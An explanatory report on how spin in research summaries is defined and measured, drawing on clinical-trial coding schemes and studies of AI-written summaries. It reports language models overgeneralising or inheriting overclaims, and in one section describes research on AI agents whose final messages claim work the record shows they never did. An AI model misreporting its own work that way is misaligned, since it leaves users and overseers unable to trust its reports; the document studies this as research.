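# Spin in AI-written research summaries: how it is measured and whether self-critique reduces it

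## What counts as spin in a research summary

Spin is reporting that makes research findings look stronger, broader or more favourable than the evidence supports. Medical researchers have studied it for years in published reports of clinical trials. Spin in AI-written summaries is now a concern too, because scientists, doctors and students increasingly rely on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise papers.

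One small example of spin comes from a trial in women with abnormal cervical smears. The trial tested whether an extra technique would help doctors find more precancerous lesions during colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument. Doctors found lesions in 19.9% of the women (218 of 1,096) with colposcopy alone and in 21.8% (238 of 1,090) with the extra technique, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints two versions of the trial's abstract, the short summary at the head of a scientific paper. The original focuses on women whose smears were only mildly abnormal, among whom the rates were 11.4% and 14.4%, and concludes that the extra technique brings "a clinically meaningful increase" in detection. The other version, which researchers edited to remove the spin, gives the result for all the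 women and concludes that the technique did not make colposcopy more effective.

The trial was randomized, meaning that chance decided which women got the extra technique, so that the two groups would otherwise be alike. Before such a trial starts, its investigators name a primary outcome, the result by which they will judge it. Here that was detection among all the women. To see whether chance could explain a result, they calculate a p-value. This trial's p-value of 0.143 means that if the technique were useless, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 14 times in 100. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and they often call a trial that misses that threshold on its primary outcome a null trial.

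A confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. The counts above give a 95% interval from about 1.5 percentage points worse to 5.3 points better. This includes both zero and a gain of five points, so the trial did not show that the technique works or that it is useless. Even the edited abstract's "not more effective" is slightly stronger than the data justify.

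The result for women with mildly abnormal smears passed the conventional 0.05 threshold (p = 0.035), but only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.07, which misses the threshold. Trials also have many possible subgroups, and the more of them an author examines, the more likely one is to seem impressive by chance.

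### Spin and its neighbours

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) defines spin as reporting strategies that present a treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or that distract readers from that outcome. Most later work builds on this definition, but others apply the term well beyond trials with nonsignificant results. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports, of which 20 defined spin as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results and 9 as a mismatch between results and conclusions. Three more counted causal language that the study design could not justify ("X increases Y", from a study that only observed X and Y together), and the last three counted overinterpreted findings.

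An overclaim is a statement that goes beyond its evidence. Spin consists of overclaims, misleading emphasis and omissions, so a text can contain spin even if every sentence is true. How much spin a researcher finds depends heavily on which omissions they count. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026) counted any failure to mention adverse events as spin, and 90% of its 160 abstracts didn't mention them. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 study of trials in a blood cancer, didn't count this omission and found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%). The two sets of trials also differ in other ways, but because the studies counted different omissions, the gap between 97% and 35% doesn't measure how much more physiotherapy researchers exaggerate.

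Spin differs from both fabrication and plain factual error. Fabrication means inventing data, whereas every number in the original colposcopy abstract is genuine. A summary that gives 28.1% where the paper has 21.8% contains a factual error. Such errors can make a treatment look better or worse, so they should roughly cancel out over many summaries, while spin tends to make findings look better. The categories overlap, because a false statement that makes a finding look better is also an overclaim, whatever caused it.

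Chiu and colleagues also separate spin from outcome reporting bias, in which investigators measure an outcome they had promised to report and then leave it out of the paper. Spin, as they define it, changes how a paper presents results it does contain, for instance by dropping a disappointing result from the abstract while keeping it in the results section. Someone checking a summary can catch spin by reading the full paper carefully, but needs the trial's original plan to catch outcome reporting bias.

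Promotional wording is harder to classify. *A Brief Overview of Spin* treats words such as "novel" and "crucial" as a linguistic form of spin, but notes that researchers disagree about how much the term should cover. A workable test is whether the word changes what a reader believes about the result. "Novel" usually doesn't, because it describes the idea rather than the finding. But in 20 of the 71 myeloma trials, authors used optimistic language for nonsignificant results, such as "encouraging" or "trend toward improvement", which suggests a benefit that the data did not show.

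The most contested boundary is between spin and legitimate simplification, since any summary has to leave out some qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether chatbots' summaries drew broader conclusions than the original texts. In one of their examples, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and the chatbot DeepSeek wrote that surgery "is associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity. They counted this as an overgeneralization, a conclusion stated for more people, settings or methods than the source states it for. Yet DeepSeek's version keeps the population and the comparison, and it is hard to imagine the change of tense misleading a reader.

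Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that a departure from an abstract's wording may be ordinary scientific inference, because abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. Peters and Chin-Yee themselves grant that broad statements are often warranted and useful. This is a good reason not to count every departure as spin, but the worst departures still count. A better test is whether the missing detail would change a reader's view of how large, how certain or how widely applicable the finding is. A verb's tense seldom would, but the fact that a trial's primary outcome was null nearly always would.

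### Two yardsticks

Experiments on language models use different standards to decide whether a statement in a summary is too strong. One is faithfulness to the source text, which means the summary claims no more than the document it summarises. The other is support by the underlying evidence, which means the summary claims no more than the data justify, regardless of what the document claims.

The colposcopy trial shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a model receives only the original, spun abstract and produces one of these sentences.

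| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the abstract? | Supported by the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rates were similar among women with high-grade abnormalities. | Yes | Yes |
| The technique brings a clinically meaningful increase in detection in women with mildly abnormal smears. | Yes | No |
| The trial found no significant gain in detection overall. | No, the abstract's conclusion points the other way | Yes |
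| Clinics should use the technique for every woman who has a colposcopy. | No | No |

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles for anything the article did not support. They found unsupported material in more than 70% of the machine-written summaries and in 76.9% of those written by BBC journalists, who had added background knowledge that was not in the article. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but even for the best system, more than 90% of the unsupported material was wrong. Maynez and colleagues noted that summarisation researchers had no consensus on whether a summary may add true facts, and argued that it may.

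Faithfulness is the easier standard to check, because it only requires comparing the summary with its source. Peters and Chin-Yee used it and did not judge whether the original papers' claims were warranted. Under this standard, a model that repeats a spun abstract word for word gets a perfect score, while one that corrects the abstract loses points.

Checking against the evidence avoids that absurdity but takes more work, because somebody has to read the full paper, or several papers, and decide how strong a claim they support. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, uses the term "claim drift" for the shift from claims the evidence licenses to stronger claims it does not. For example, a laboratory test may license the claim that a drug is a promising candidate under the conditions tested, but not that it is a proven therapy.

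In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined long reports that AI systems write from many documents. They looked for conclusions more decisive than those documents together allow, which they call smoothing. Such a conclusion can have a citation that supports it, while other documents on the same reading list, or another table in the cited paper, contain evidence against it.

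### Added spin, inherited spin and a model's own work

Added spin is spin that appears in a summary but not in its source text. Peters and Chin-Yee give an example about an operation on the leg veins for patients at risk of amputation. The abstract's conclusion was that the operation "was safe and could be performed successfully". In DeepSeek's summary, it became "a safe and effective treatment option" that offers significant benefits. Surgeons can perform an operation successfully without helping the patient, so "effective" is a new and stronger claim.

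Inherited spin is spin that a summary takes over from its source. Press offices produced it long before language models did. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 41 trials from abstract to press release to news story. Seventeen of the abstracts had spin in their conclusions, and for 16 of these the press release and the news story repeated it. Of the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, only 3 had spin in the press release, and the news stories repeated that too. Most of the spin that reached the public was therefore already in the abstract. The study cannot prove that press officers copied it from the abstract, since a trial's authors are often quoted in the press release as well, but the pattern makes the abstract the likely source.

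Where the spin came from matters a great deal when testing a model, though it makes no difference to someone reading the summary. A test that uses only careful, well-worded papers can reveal added spin but will miss inherited spin. To detect inherited spin, a test needs source texts that are already spun, ideally paired with neutral versions of the same results, as in the colposcopy example.

The third situation arises when a model describes work it did itself. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files and running programs, and then writes up what it did. There is no outside paper to check this write-up against, so it is compared with the record of the agent's actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count an agent as overclaiming when its final message reports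 work that the record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This criterion does not depend on the quality of the work, so an agent that admits it skipped half the files has not overclaimed, even if its review is poor.

### Why intent is not part of the definition

Spin in research need not be deliberate, although the word suggests a plan when used about politics. Boutron and colleagues include the phrase "whatever their motive" in their definition. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, likewise allow that authors may spin their findings "consciously or unconsciously". *“Spin” in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) quotes a line from Boutron's group in which the possible causes range from ignorance through unconscious bias to "wilful intent to deceive".

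The practical reason is that researchers rarely have evidence of intent. Litigation over the drug Neurontin gave them an unusual chance to look for it by making internal company documents public. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (2012) compares those documents with the published trials and identifies spin in publications from 8 of 12 trials. For one of the eight, company emails describe the decision to spin the findings. For the other seven, the researchers still identified spin by what the publications emphasised, concluded or explained away, even though they had the company's documents.

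The case for leaving intent out of the definition of spin is even stronger for language models. It is unclear what a motive would be in a model, and a coder who had to establish one before recording an overclaim would record very few. Two people can, however, separately compare a text with its evidence and then check their results against each other. The drawback is that one label covers both careless and deceitful overclaims, so a high rate of spin is not by itself evidence of dishonesty in a person or a model.

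### Two questions about language models

To establish that language models systematically overstate research, a study has to show that their errors lean towards the stronger claim, or that they produce more overclaims than the source texts or than human writers with the same task. A handful of bad summaries or a count of overclaims alone is not enough. Studies often express such comparisons as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. If 50 of 100 human summaries contain an overclaim, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. If 80 of 100 machine summaries do, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the odds ratio is 4. But the machine summaries are only 1.6 times as likely to contain an overclaim, so reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" can exaggerate the difference.

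A user can ask a model to find or list its overclaims, either in the prompt (the user's written instruction to the model) or in a second pass over the finished text. This may not help, because a model could recognise spin when asked about it and still write spun summaries. The model might also overcorrect. For example, a summary of the colposcopy trial that called the extra technique worthless would replace one unsupported claim with another.

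## The coding schemes developed for clinical trials

In 2010, Boutron's group published *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, which gave the first systematic count of spin in published trials and the standard definition of the term. They searched the medical journal database MEDLINE for randomized trials published in December 2006 and examined 616 reports. They included the 72 whose trials compared separate groups of patients, clearly named a primary outcome, and had a p-value of 0.05 or more for that outcome.

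Restricting the sample to null trials makes spin much easier to recognise. If the main comparison shows no significant difference, a conclusion that the treatment works must rest on something else, which a coder can look for. In a successful trial some enthusiasm is justified, so the coder would have to decide how much is too much. But the resulting percentages apply only to null trials, where authors have the most reason to play down the main result.

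### What the coders looked for

Two readers went through each article with a standard form they had tested beforehand. One strategy they looked for was drawing attention to another result that did reach significance. This might be a secondary outcome, such as quality of life in a trial designed to measure survival, or a result from a subgroup, as in the colposcopy abstract, or from a changed set of patients, such as only those who took all their tablets. It might also be a within-group change, meaning that treated patients were better at the end of the trial than at the start.

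Within-group changes are especially misleading, because patients often improve without any effective treatment. Suppose that patients on a new drug improve by 10 points on a symptom scale and patients on a placebo by 8, each with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 4.5 points. The improvement is statistically significant on the drug (p = 0.03) but not on the placebo (p = 0.08), so an author can truthfully write that only the drug group improved significantly. But the point of the trial was to compare the groups, and the 2-point gap between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75).

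Another strategy is to present a null result as evidence that two treatments work equally well. Yun and colleagues reprint the abstract of a breast cancer trial that concluded that "treatment A" was "at least as effective" as "comparator B". The trial's hazard ratio, which compares how fast the cancer progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The rate of progression on treatment A could therefore plausibly have been anywhere from 26% lower to 14% higher than on comparator B. To show that one treatment is no worse than another, researchers normally run a noninferiority trial, in which they decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable and then try to rule out a difference that large.

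The most direct strategy is to claim a benefit despite a null primary outcome. Some authors leave the null result out of their conclusion, while others report it but emphasize the favorable results.

The scheme also grades spin. Its extent is the number of sections of the article that contain it. Its level depends on how the conclusion handles the null result, and Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, set out the rules they used:

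- High: the conclusion doesn't acknowledge the null primary outcome, expresses no uncertainty and doesn't call for further trials.
- Moderate: it doesn't acknowledge the null outcome, but it either expresses some uncertainty or calls for further trials.
- Low: it acknowledges the null outcome, or it both expresses uncertainty and calls for further trials.

### How common spin is in null trials

In Boutron's sample, 42 of the 72 abstracts (58%) had spin in their conclusions, and 17 of the 72 had conclusions that discussed only how effective the treatment was. More than 40% of the articles had spin in at least two sections of the main text.

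Khan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 93 null trials of treatments for heart and circulatory disease, published between 2015 and 2017 in six prestigious journals. They found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. The two studies give similar figures for most sections.

| Section of the article | Boutron and colleagues, 72 trials | Khan and colleagues, 93 trials |
|---|---|---|
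| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Abstract, results | 38% | 41% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 58% | 48% |
| Main text, results | 29% | 38% |
| Main text, discussion | 43% | 38% |
| Main text, conclusions | 50% | 54% |

The drop from 58% to 48% in abstract conclusions is not good evidence that authors have improved. The 95% confidence intervals (46% to 70% and 38% to 58%) overlap substantially, and Khan and colleagues looked only at elite journals. In both samples, the conclusions had more spin than the results. This is a problem for anyone who reads only the end of an abstract, and it means that a summary based on the abstract alone starts from the part of the article that authors spin most.

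Most of the spin in the heart trials was mild. Khan and colleagues rated the spin in 30 abstract conclusions as low, 6 as moderate and 5 as high. (These add up to 41, although elsewhere in the article they count 45 abstracts with spin in the conclusions.) So the typical author had either admitted the null result or hedged and asked for more research. A figure such as "spin in 57% of abstracts" doesn't show how severe the spin was.

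The evidence that companies selling the treatments are to blame for spin is weak. Khan and colleagues found no association between spin and industry funding or the conflicts of interest of the first and last authors. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) examined 52 cancer trials that had failed to show that a treatment was no worse than the existing one, and found spin in 39 (75%). The odds of spin were about five times as high in trials without commercial funding, but with so few trials the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 22, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

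### Studies without randomization

Many medical studies don't assign treatments at random. They may follow patients whose doctors chose the treatment, or measure the same patients before and after it. Authors can spin these studies in another way, by writing as though the treatment caused an improvement when the design can't establish that.

Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015) developed a scheme for classifying spin in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*. They listed types of spin from earlier research, tested the list on 15 articles, and revised it until they all agreed. They then applied it to the abstracts of 128 studies of treatments published between 2011 and 2013 in 25 journals from one open-access publisher, BioMed Central.

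The scheme has 14 types in three categories. Misleading reporting covers what the abstract leaves out or dresses up. Misleading interpretation covers conclusions that don't follow from the results. Inadequate extrapolation covers conclusions that go beyond the patients, treatments or outcomes in the study. The types that Lazarus and colleagues found in more than one abstract were these:

| Category | Type of spin | Abstracts (of 128) |
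|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | Harms missing or played down | 34 (27%) |
| | Promotional wording | 33 (26%) |
| | Selective reporting of outcomes | 15 (12%) |
| Misleading interpretation | Causal language | 68 (53%) |
| | Safety claimed from a nonsignificant difference | 15 (12%) |
| | Equivalence claimed from a nonsignificant difference | 13 (10%) |
| | Benefit claimed from a nonsignificant difference | 7 (5%) |
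| Inadequate extrapolation | Unjustified advice for clinical practice | 25 (20%) |
| | Conclusion extended to other patients, treatments or outcomes | 11 (9%) |

In all, 107 abstracts (84%) had at least one type of spin, and the median abstract had two.

Causal language was by far the most common type of spin. For example, researchers who treated seven patients with bleeding around the brain wrote that the hormone erythropoietin "increases" oxygen pressure in brain tissue. They only compared the patients before and after treatment, so they could not know what would have happened without it. Of the 128 studies in the sample, 44 had no comparison group or an unclear one.

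However, the rule for causal language is broad, covering words such as "effective", "improve" and "enhance", and confident phrases such as "this study shows that". Lazarus and colleagues accepted statements that patients "showed improvements" after treatment, and they exempted studies that used certain statistical techniques to make up for the lack of randomization. Still, writing about a treatment without any of the listed words takes some effort, and a reader who sees "effective" in a study of seven patients may discount the word. The 53% therefore includes both serious claims about cause and effect and ordinary loose wording.

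### Systematic reviews

Systematic reviews gather all the studies on a question, and many combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Review authors have to choose which analyses to emphasise, so they can spin the evidence even if they report every study fairly. In *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2016), Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues identified 39 types of spin in reviews from earlier research and their own discussions. They sorted these into much the same three categories as Lazarus and colleagues. Twenty-one of the types can occur in a title or abstract, and 13 are specific to reviews.

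One type of spin specific to reviews is being vague about how much evidence supports the main result. The abstract of one review mentioned 36 trials but not that only 8 contributed to the analysis of the primary outcome. Another review concluded that albumin, a blood protein given to seriously ill patients, "is a safe treatment". The risk of death with albumin was 1.11 times as high across all patients (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.28) and 1.76 times as high for patients with burns (0.91 to 2.78). Neither result was statistically significant, but the data for burns patients were compatible with nearly three times the risk.

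Yavchitz and colleagues also invited 476 members of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, to rank the 21 types of spin that can occur in abstracts. They analysed the answers of 122. Each participant sorted the types, shown on virtual cards, into seven bins, from least to most likely to distort a reader's interpretation.

Other researchers have since used the highest-ranked types as a checklist. Abesteh, Abdel Khalik and colleagues (2025), in *The presence of spin is commonly found in the abstracts*, applied nine of them to 16 reviews of robot-assisted partial knee replacement and found spin in 12. The seven types that the Cochrane members ranked most severe are below, with the number of knee reviews containing each.

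| Severity rank | Type of spin in the abstract | Knee reviews (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice for clinical practice that the findings don't support | 1 |
| 2 | Title suggesting a benefit that the findings don't support | 2 |
| 3 | Selective reporting or overemphasis of favourable results on efficacy | 10 |
| 4 | Safety claimed from a nonsignificant result with a wide confidence interval | 3 |
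| 5 | Benefit claimed although the underlying studies have a high risk of bias | 6 |
| 6 | Selective reporting or overemphasis of favourable results on harms | 1 |
| 7 | Conclusion extended to a different treatment | 1 |

The type of spin that experts consider worst is thus not necessarily common, and a single percentage for "any spin" counts a misleading title the same as a mild overemphasis. But the ranking is only informed opinion. Only about a quarter of the people invited took part, and they judged how misleading each type would be without testing this on readers.

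### Whether the coding is subjective

In most of these studies, two people with training in research methods independently read the abstract and the full text and record on a standard form which types of spin they see. They discuss their disagreements, and a third person decides if they can't agree. Many teams also report kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond what would be expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

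Khan and colleagues' kappas ranged from 0.64 for the results sections of abstracts to 0.79 for those of main texts. These values count as substantial agreement by the usual convention, but with 93 articles they are imprecise. For abstract conclusions, for example, the kappa was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.87. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the rules are good, since two people who have learned the same dubious rule will still agree when they apply it.

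Yavchitz and colleagues acknowledged that identifying spin is "a subjective task" and proposed clear definitions as a partial remedy. In *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*, Shinohara, Suganuma and colleagues (2017) argued more forcefully that Boutron's approach depends too much on the investigator's viewpoint. They tried to replace the search for spin with a comparison of two separate classifications.

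One study examined 60 psychiatric trials whose abstracts claimed that a treatment worked. Coders read each abstract's conclusion without seeing the full text and recorded whether it claimed that the treatment was superior, superior in some respects, or as good as the standard treatment. They separately recorded whether all, some or none of the primary outcomes in the full text were statistically significant. A fixed rule then determined which abstracts were overstated. For example, an unqualified claim of superiority required every primary outcome to be significant, and a claim of equal effectiveness required a successful noninferiority trial. By this rule, 20 of the 60 abstracts (33%) were overstated.

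The coders agreed very well on the findings in the full texts (kappa 0.83) but less well on the claims in the abstracts (0.62). Authors often wrote that a treatment "may be effective" or has "potential", and a rule can't settle how strong a claim that is. The method is also narrower, since it can't detect missing harms, promotional wording or advice that goes beyond the evidence. It also counted three abstracts as overstated because their articles never named a primary outcome.

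More detailed instructions help, but they can introduce arbitrary decisions. Tier and colleagues, who coded the trials of robots in physiotherapy, had a checklist item for recommending a treatment whose effect was too small to matter to patients. They planned to use published thresholds for the smallest worthwhile effect, but none of the five trials in their pilot reported one. Searching the literature was slow and often turned up no threshold or several. For trials that reported none, they settled on 15% of the measurement scale or, for measures without a scale, a 15% difference. A different cut-off would have changed which recommendations counted as spin.

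Some individual codings are also debatable. Lazarus and colleagues, for example, classify as spin a claim that the drug valproate caused "no significant cardiovascular compromise" in a study of 54 patients with prolonged seizures. As evidence, they cite death rates of 30% and 11% in the two groups. But the higher rate was in the group that received the comparison drug, phenytoin, so the deaths are a poor argument for the coding. The coding may still be right, because a study of 54 patients is too small to establish that a drug is safe.

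The grades are even less comparable between studies than the counts. Khan and colleagues graded spin as "high" only if the conclusion omitted the null result, any uncertainty and any call for further trials. Lazarus and colleagues did not require a null result, since their sample wasn't limited to null studies. Ito and colleagues added the condition that the authors recommend the treatment for clinical use. The share of abstract conclusions with high spin was 5% in the first study, 48% in the second and 15% in the third, but it is unknown how much of that spread comes from the definitions.

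All of these schemes also leave out understatement of a treatment's benefit. Yavchitz and colleagues did so deliberately, partly because earlier schemes had. But understatement is common. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* examined 120 treatment comparisons from 94 trial reports. For 65 of the comparisons (54%), the authors concluded that the treatment had no benefit, which a nonsignificant result doesn't establish, and only 3 of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty when drawing conclusions. A coder using Boutron's scheme would find no spin in a flat statement that a new treatment doesn't work, even if the confidence interval includes a large benefit.

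The method still has value despite these objections. Independent coders with written rules agree far more often than they would by chance, and some of the statements they flag, such as the claim that albumin is safe, are hard to defend under any definition of spin.

### Whether spin changes what readers think

In a randomized trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin misleads expert readers. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials with null results, all with spin in their conclusions, and rewrote each one without it. Yun and colleagues later reused the 30 pairs of abstracts on language models.

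The trial's registration, Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris' *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, describes the planned design. One researcher rewrote the abstracts according to written guidelines and another checked them. Each new version had to be within 25 words of the original's length. The researchers removed the names of authors and journals and replaced treatment names with labels such as "treatment A", so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew. Ten of the original abstracts had a high level of spin, meaning the conclusion did not acknowledge the null primary outcome, and 20 had a low level.

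The 300 participants were clinicians with research experience. They had published trials, were running trials, or reviewed for French national grants. Each read one abstract, with 150 reading a spun version and 150 a rewritten version. Each version was meant to have five readers. Participants thought they were answering a survey about how people interpret abstracts and didn't know the study was about spin.

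The main question was how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average scores for this and the other questions.

| Rating (0 to 10) | With spin | Without spin | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the treatment | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
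| Rigour of the trial | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.029 |
| Importance of the study | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Interest in another trial | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.061 |

Spin therefore made the treatments seem more beneficial, but not by much. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35 points, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. The interval also implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 3 points, so the average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even with spin, readers were sceptical of the treatments, rating them well below the middle of the scale on average.

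The lower rating for rigour is more surprising. Perhaps some readers noticed that a spun abstract didn't state its main result plainly and trusted the trial less, though the study didn't test that explanation. The result is also less secure than the one for benefit, because it is one of four secondary outcomes, and a p-value of 0.034 would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests. The published abstract gives the confidence interval as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero, but a minus sign is probably missing from the upper limit. An interval centred on −0.59 should end at −0.05, which also fits the p-value.

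Two later accounts have misreported the study. Tier and colleagues write that each clinician read two abstracts, one with spin and one without, and that those who saw spin rated the methods as more rigorous. The ASCO Post describes the abstracts with spin as the rewritten ones. The study's published abstract contradicts both accounts, and Chiu and colleagues also report that clinicians who saw spin rated the methods as less rigorous.

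In rewriting the breast cancer abstract, the researchers replaced "as effective as" with "not more effective than" and deleted the suggestion that treatment A was a new option for patients. They also added the death rates (35.4% with treatment A and 33.5% with comparator B) and a null result on another outcome, and removed some figures that favoured treatment A. The trial thus measured the combined effect of wording, emphasis and omission. If "not more effective" slightly understates what the data allow, some of the 0.71 points may come from readers of the rewritten versions being too pessimistic.

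*An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature* summarises a 2021 randomized trial in which Ghannad, Yang and colleagues tested an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the conclusions of manuscript abstracts. The intervention had no significant effect, which is a reason to test such remedies before relying on them.

### How much spin people add when they retell research

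The studies above concern researchers describing their own work. A language model that summarises a paper has a role more like a university press officer's, which is to retell someone else's findings for a wider audience. The best-known study of press officers' work is Sumner and colleagues (2014), *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases on health and biomedical research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories.

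Their coders compared the strength of statements in each press release with that of the corresponding statements in the paper. Forty percent of the press releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, and 33% made stronger causal claims. Of the press releases about animal research, 36% drew conclusions about humans that went beyond the paper's.

News stories largely followed the press releases. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Sumner and colleagues report an odds ratio of 20, although exaggerated stories were only 4.5 times as common when the press release exaggerated. For advice the figures were 58% and 17%, and for conclusions about humans 86% and 10%. The study was observational, so it can't prove that journalists took the exaggeration from the press releases, but they seldom added it when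 the press release had none.

These figures measure added spin, because coders used the paper itself as the standard. In an earlier study of 70 randomized trials, Yavchitz and colleagues instead compared press releases with the trials' results. Of the 42 trials whose abstracts had no spin, 7 (17%) had spin in the press release. The human baseline for added spin therefore depends on what coders count. It is about one in six if they look for a distorted account of a trial's results, and a third or more if they count any advice or causal claim stronger than the paper's.

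## Coding an AI summary for spin, step by step

Coders of clinical trials compare an abstract with the full article. An AI summary adds a third text, which they must compare with the evidence to see whether it contains spin, and with the text the model read to see where any spin came from. Tier and colleagues note that no spin checklist is generally accepted even for trial abstracts, so researchers coding AI summaries have to adapt one.

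### From source text to coded pairs

The sample should include both spun and clean source texts. Coders need the full article for each, even if the model sees only the abstract, because they can't tell from the abstract alone what it omits. Generating several summaries of each source also helps, since a model may overclaim in one and not in another.

Before anyone reads the summaries, the researchers should write down each study's primary outcome. Some studies don't specify one, including 27.5% of the trials of robots in physiotherapy that Tier and colleagues coded. The coders treated every outcome in those trials as primary, but some trials had more than 20, far too many for an abstract to report. Tier and colleagues now recommend using the first outcome in the methods section instead.

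The next step is to split each text into claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model for this, with instructions to list every statement that a reader could agree or disagree with, keep each at its original strength, and skip plain descriptions of procedure. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition, limited to original claims, findings or results that are central to a paper's contribution. The broad definition suits summaries better, because even a passing remark about safety can be spin. If a sentence makes two claims, coders should code each one separately.

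A list of claims can't show what a summary omits, so coders also need a short checklist of details whose absence would mislead a reader. The checklist should cover at least the primary outcome, the uncertainty of the result, the harms and the study design.

Coders then assign each unsupported claim to a category from the medical schemes, some of which need adjusting. In *Linguistic spin in randomized controlled trials about age-related macular degeneration*, Veldhuis, Nuijts and colleagues (2022) coded the wording of 96 trials on a common eye disease. One of their seven categories was calling a favourable result "significant" without giving a p-value or confidence interval, which they found in the results sections of 30 abstracts. The rule is fair for journal articles, but summaries written for patients rarely include a p-value, so almost any that used the word "significant" would count as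 spun.

Coders should judge the source and the summary separately, because someone who has just read a spun abstract may find the same wording natural in the summary. Coders also shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the text, since those who expect chatbots to exaggerate will probably find more exaggeration. Researchers can remove model names and formatting that suggests a model, and mix in summaries written by people, though some readers will still recognise machine prose. The selection of claims can also reveal what coders aren't supposed to know. When Liao and colleagues had people check 46 claims that a model had withdrawn while revising papers, they added 12 that it had kept or only softened.

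The coders wait until this point to match each claim in the summary with its counterpart in the source. Liao and colleagues record whether a revised text keeps, strengthens, weakens, retracts or drops a claim, or limits it to the settings tested. Coders also need a label for claims that appear only in the summary. They count an unsupported claim as inherited spin if the summary keeps it from the source, and as added spin if the summary strengthens or introduces it. They should separately note any claim that is weaker than the evidence allows, because the trial schemes do not cover understatement.

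### Translating the categories to other fields

The medical categories assume a trial with patients and a primary outcome. For a paper in machine learning, the nearest equivalents might be these:

| In a clinical trial | In a machine-learning paper |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Benchmark and measure chosen before the experiment |
| Favourable subgroup | Best run, or the one dataset on which the method wins |
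| Improvement within one group | Gain over the method's own earlier version, without a rival for comparison |
| Equivalence claimed from a nonsignificant difference | "Matches" a rival on a test too small to tell them apart |
| Missing harms | Missing computing costs, or losses on other tasks |
| Causal language without randomization | An explanation of why the method works, without an experiment that isolates the cause |
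| Conclusion extended to other patients | Conclusion extended to other models, languages or tasks |
| Unjustified advice for clinical practice | Unjustified advice to put the system into use |

For example, suppose a new method averages 71% over five runs, its best run reaches 74%, and a rival averages 70%. A summary that reports "74% against 70%" uses two accurate numbers, but it compares the new method's best run with the rival's average. This is selective reporting, like reporting only the subgroup in which a drug worked.

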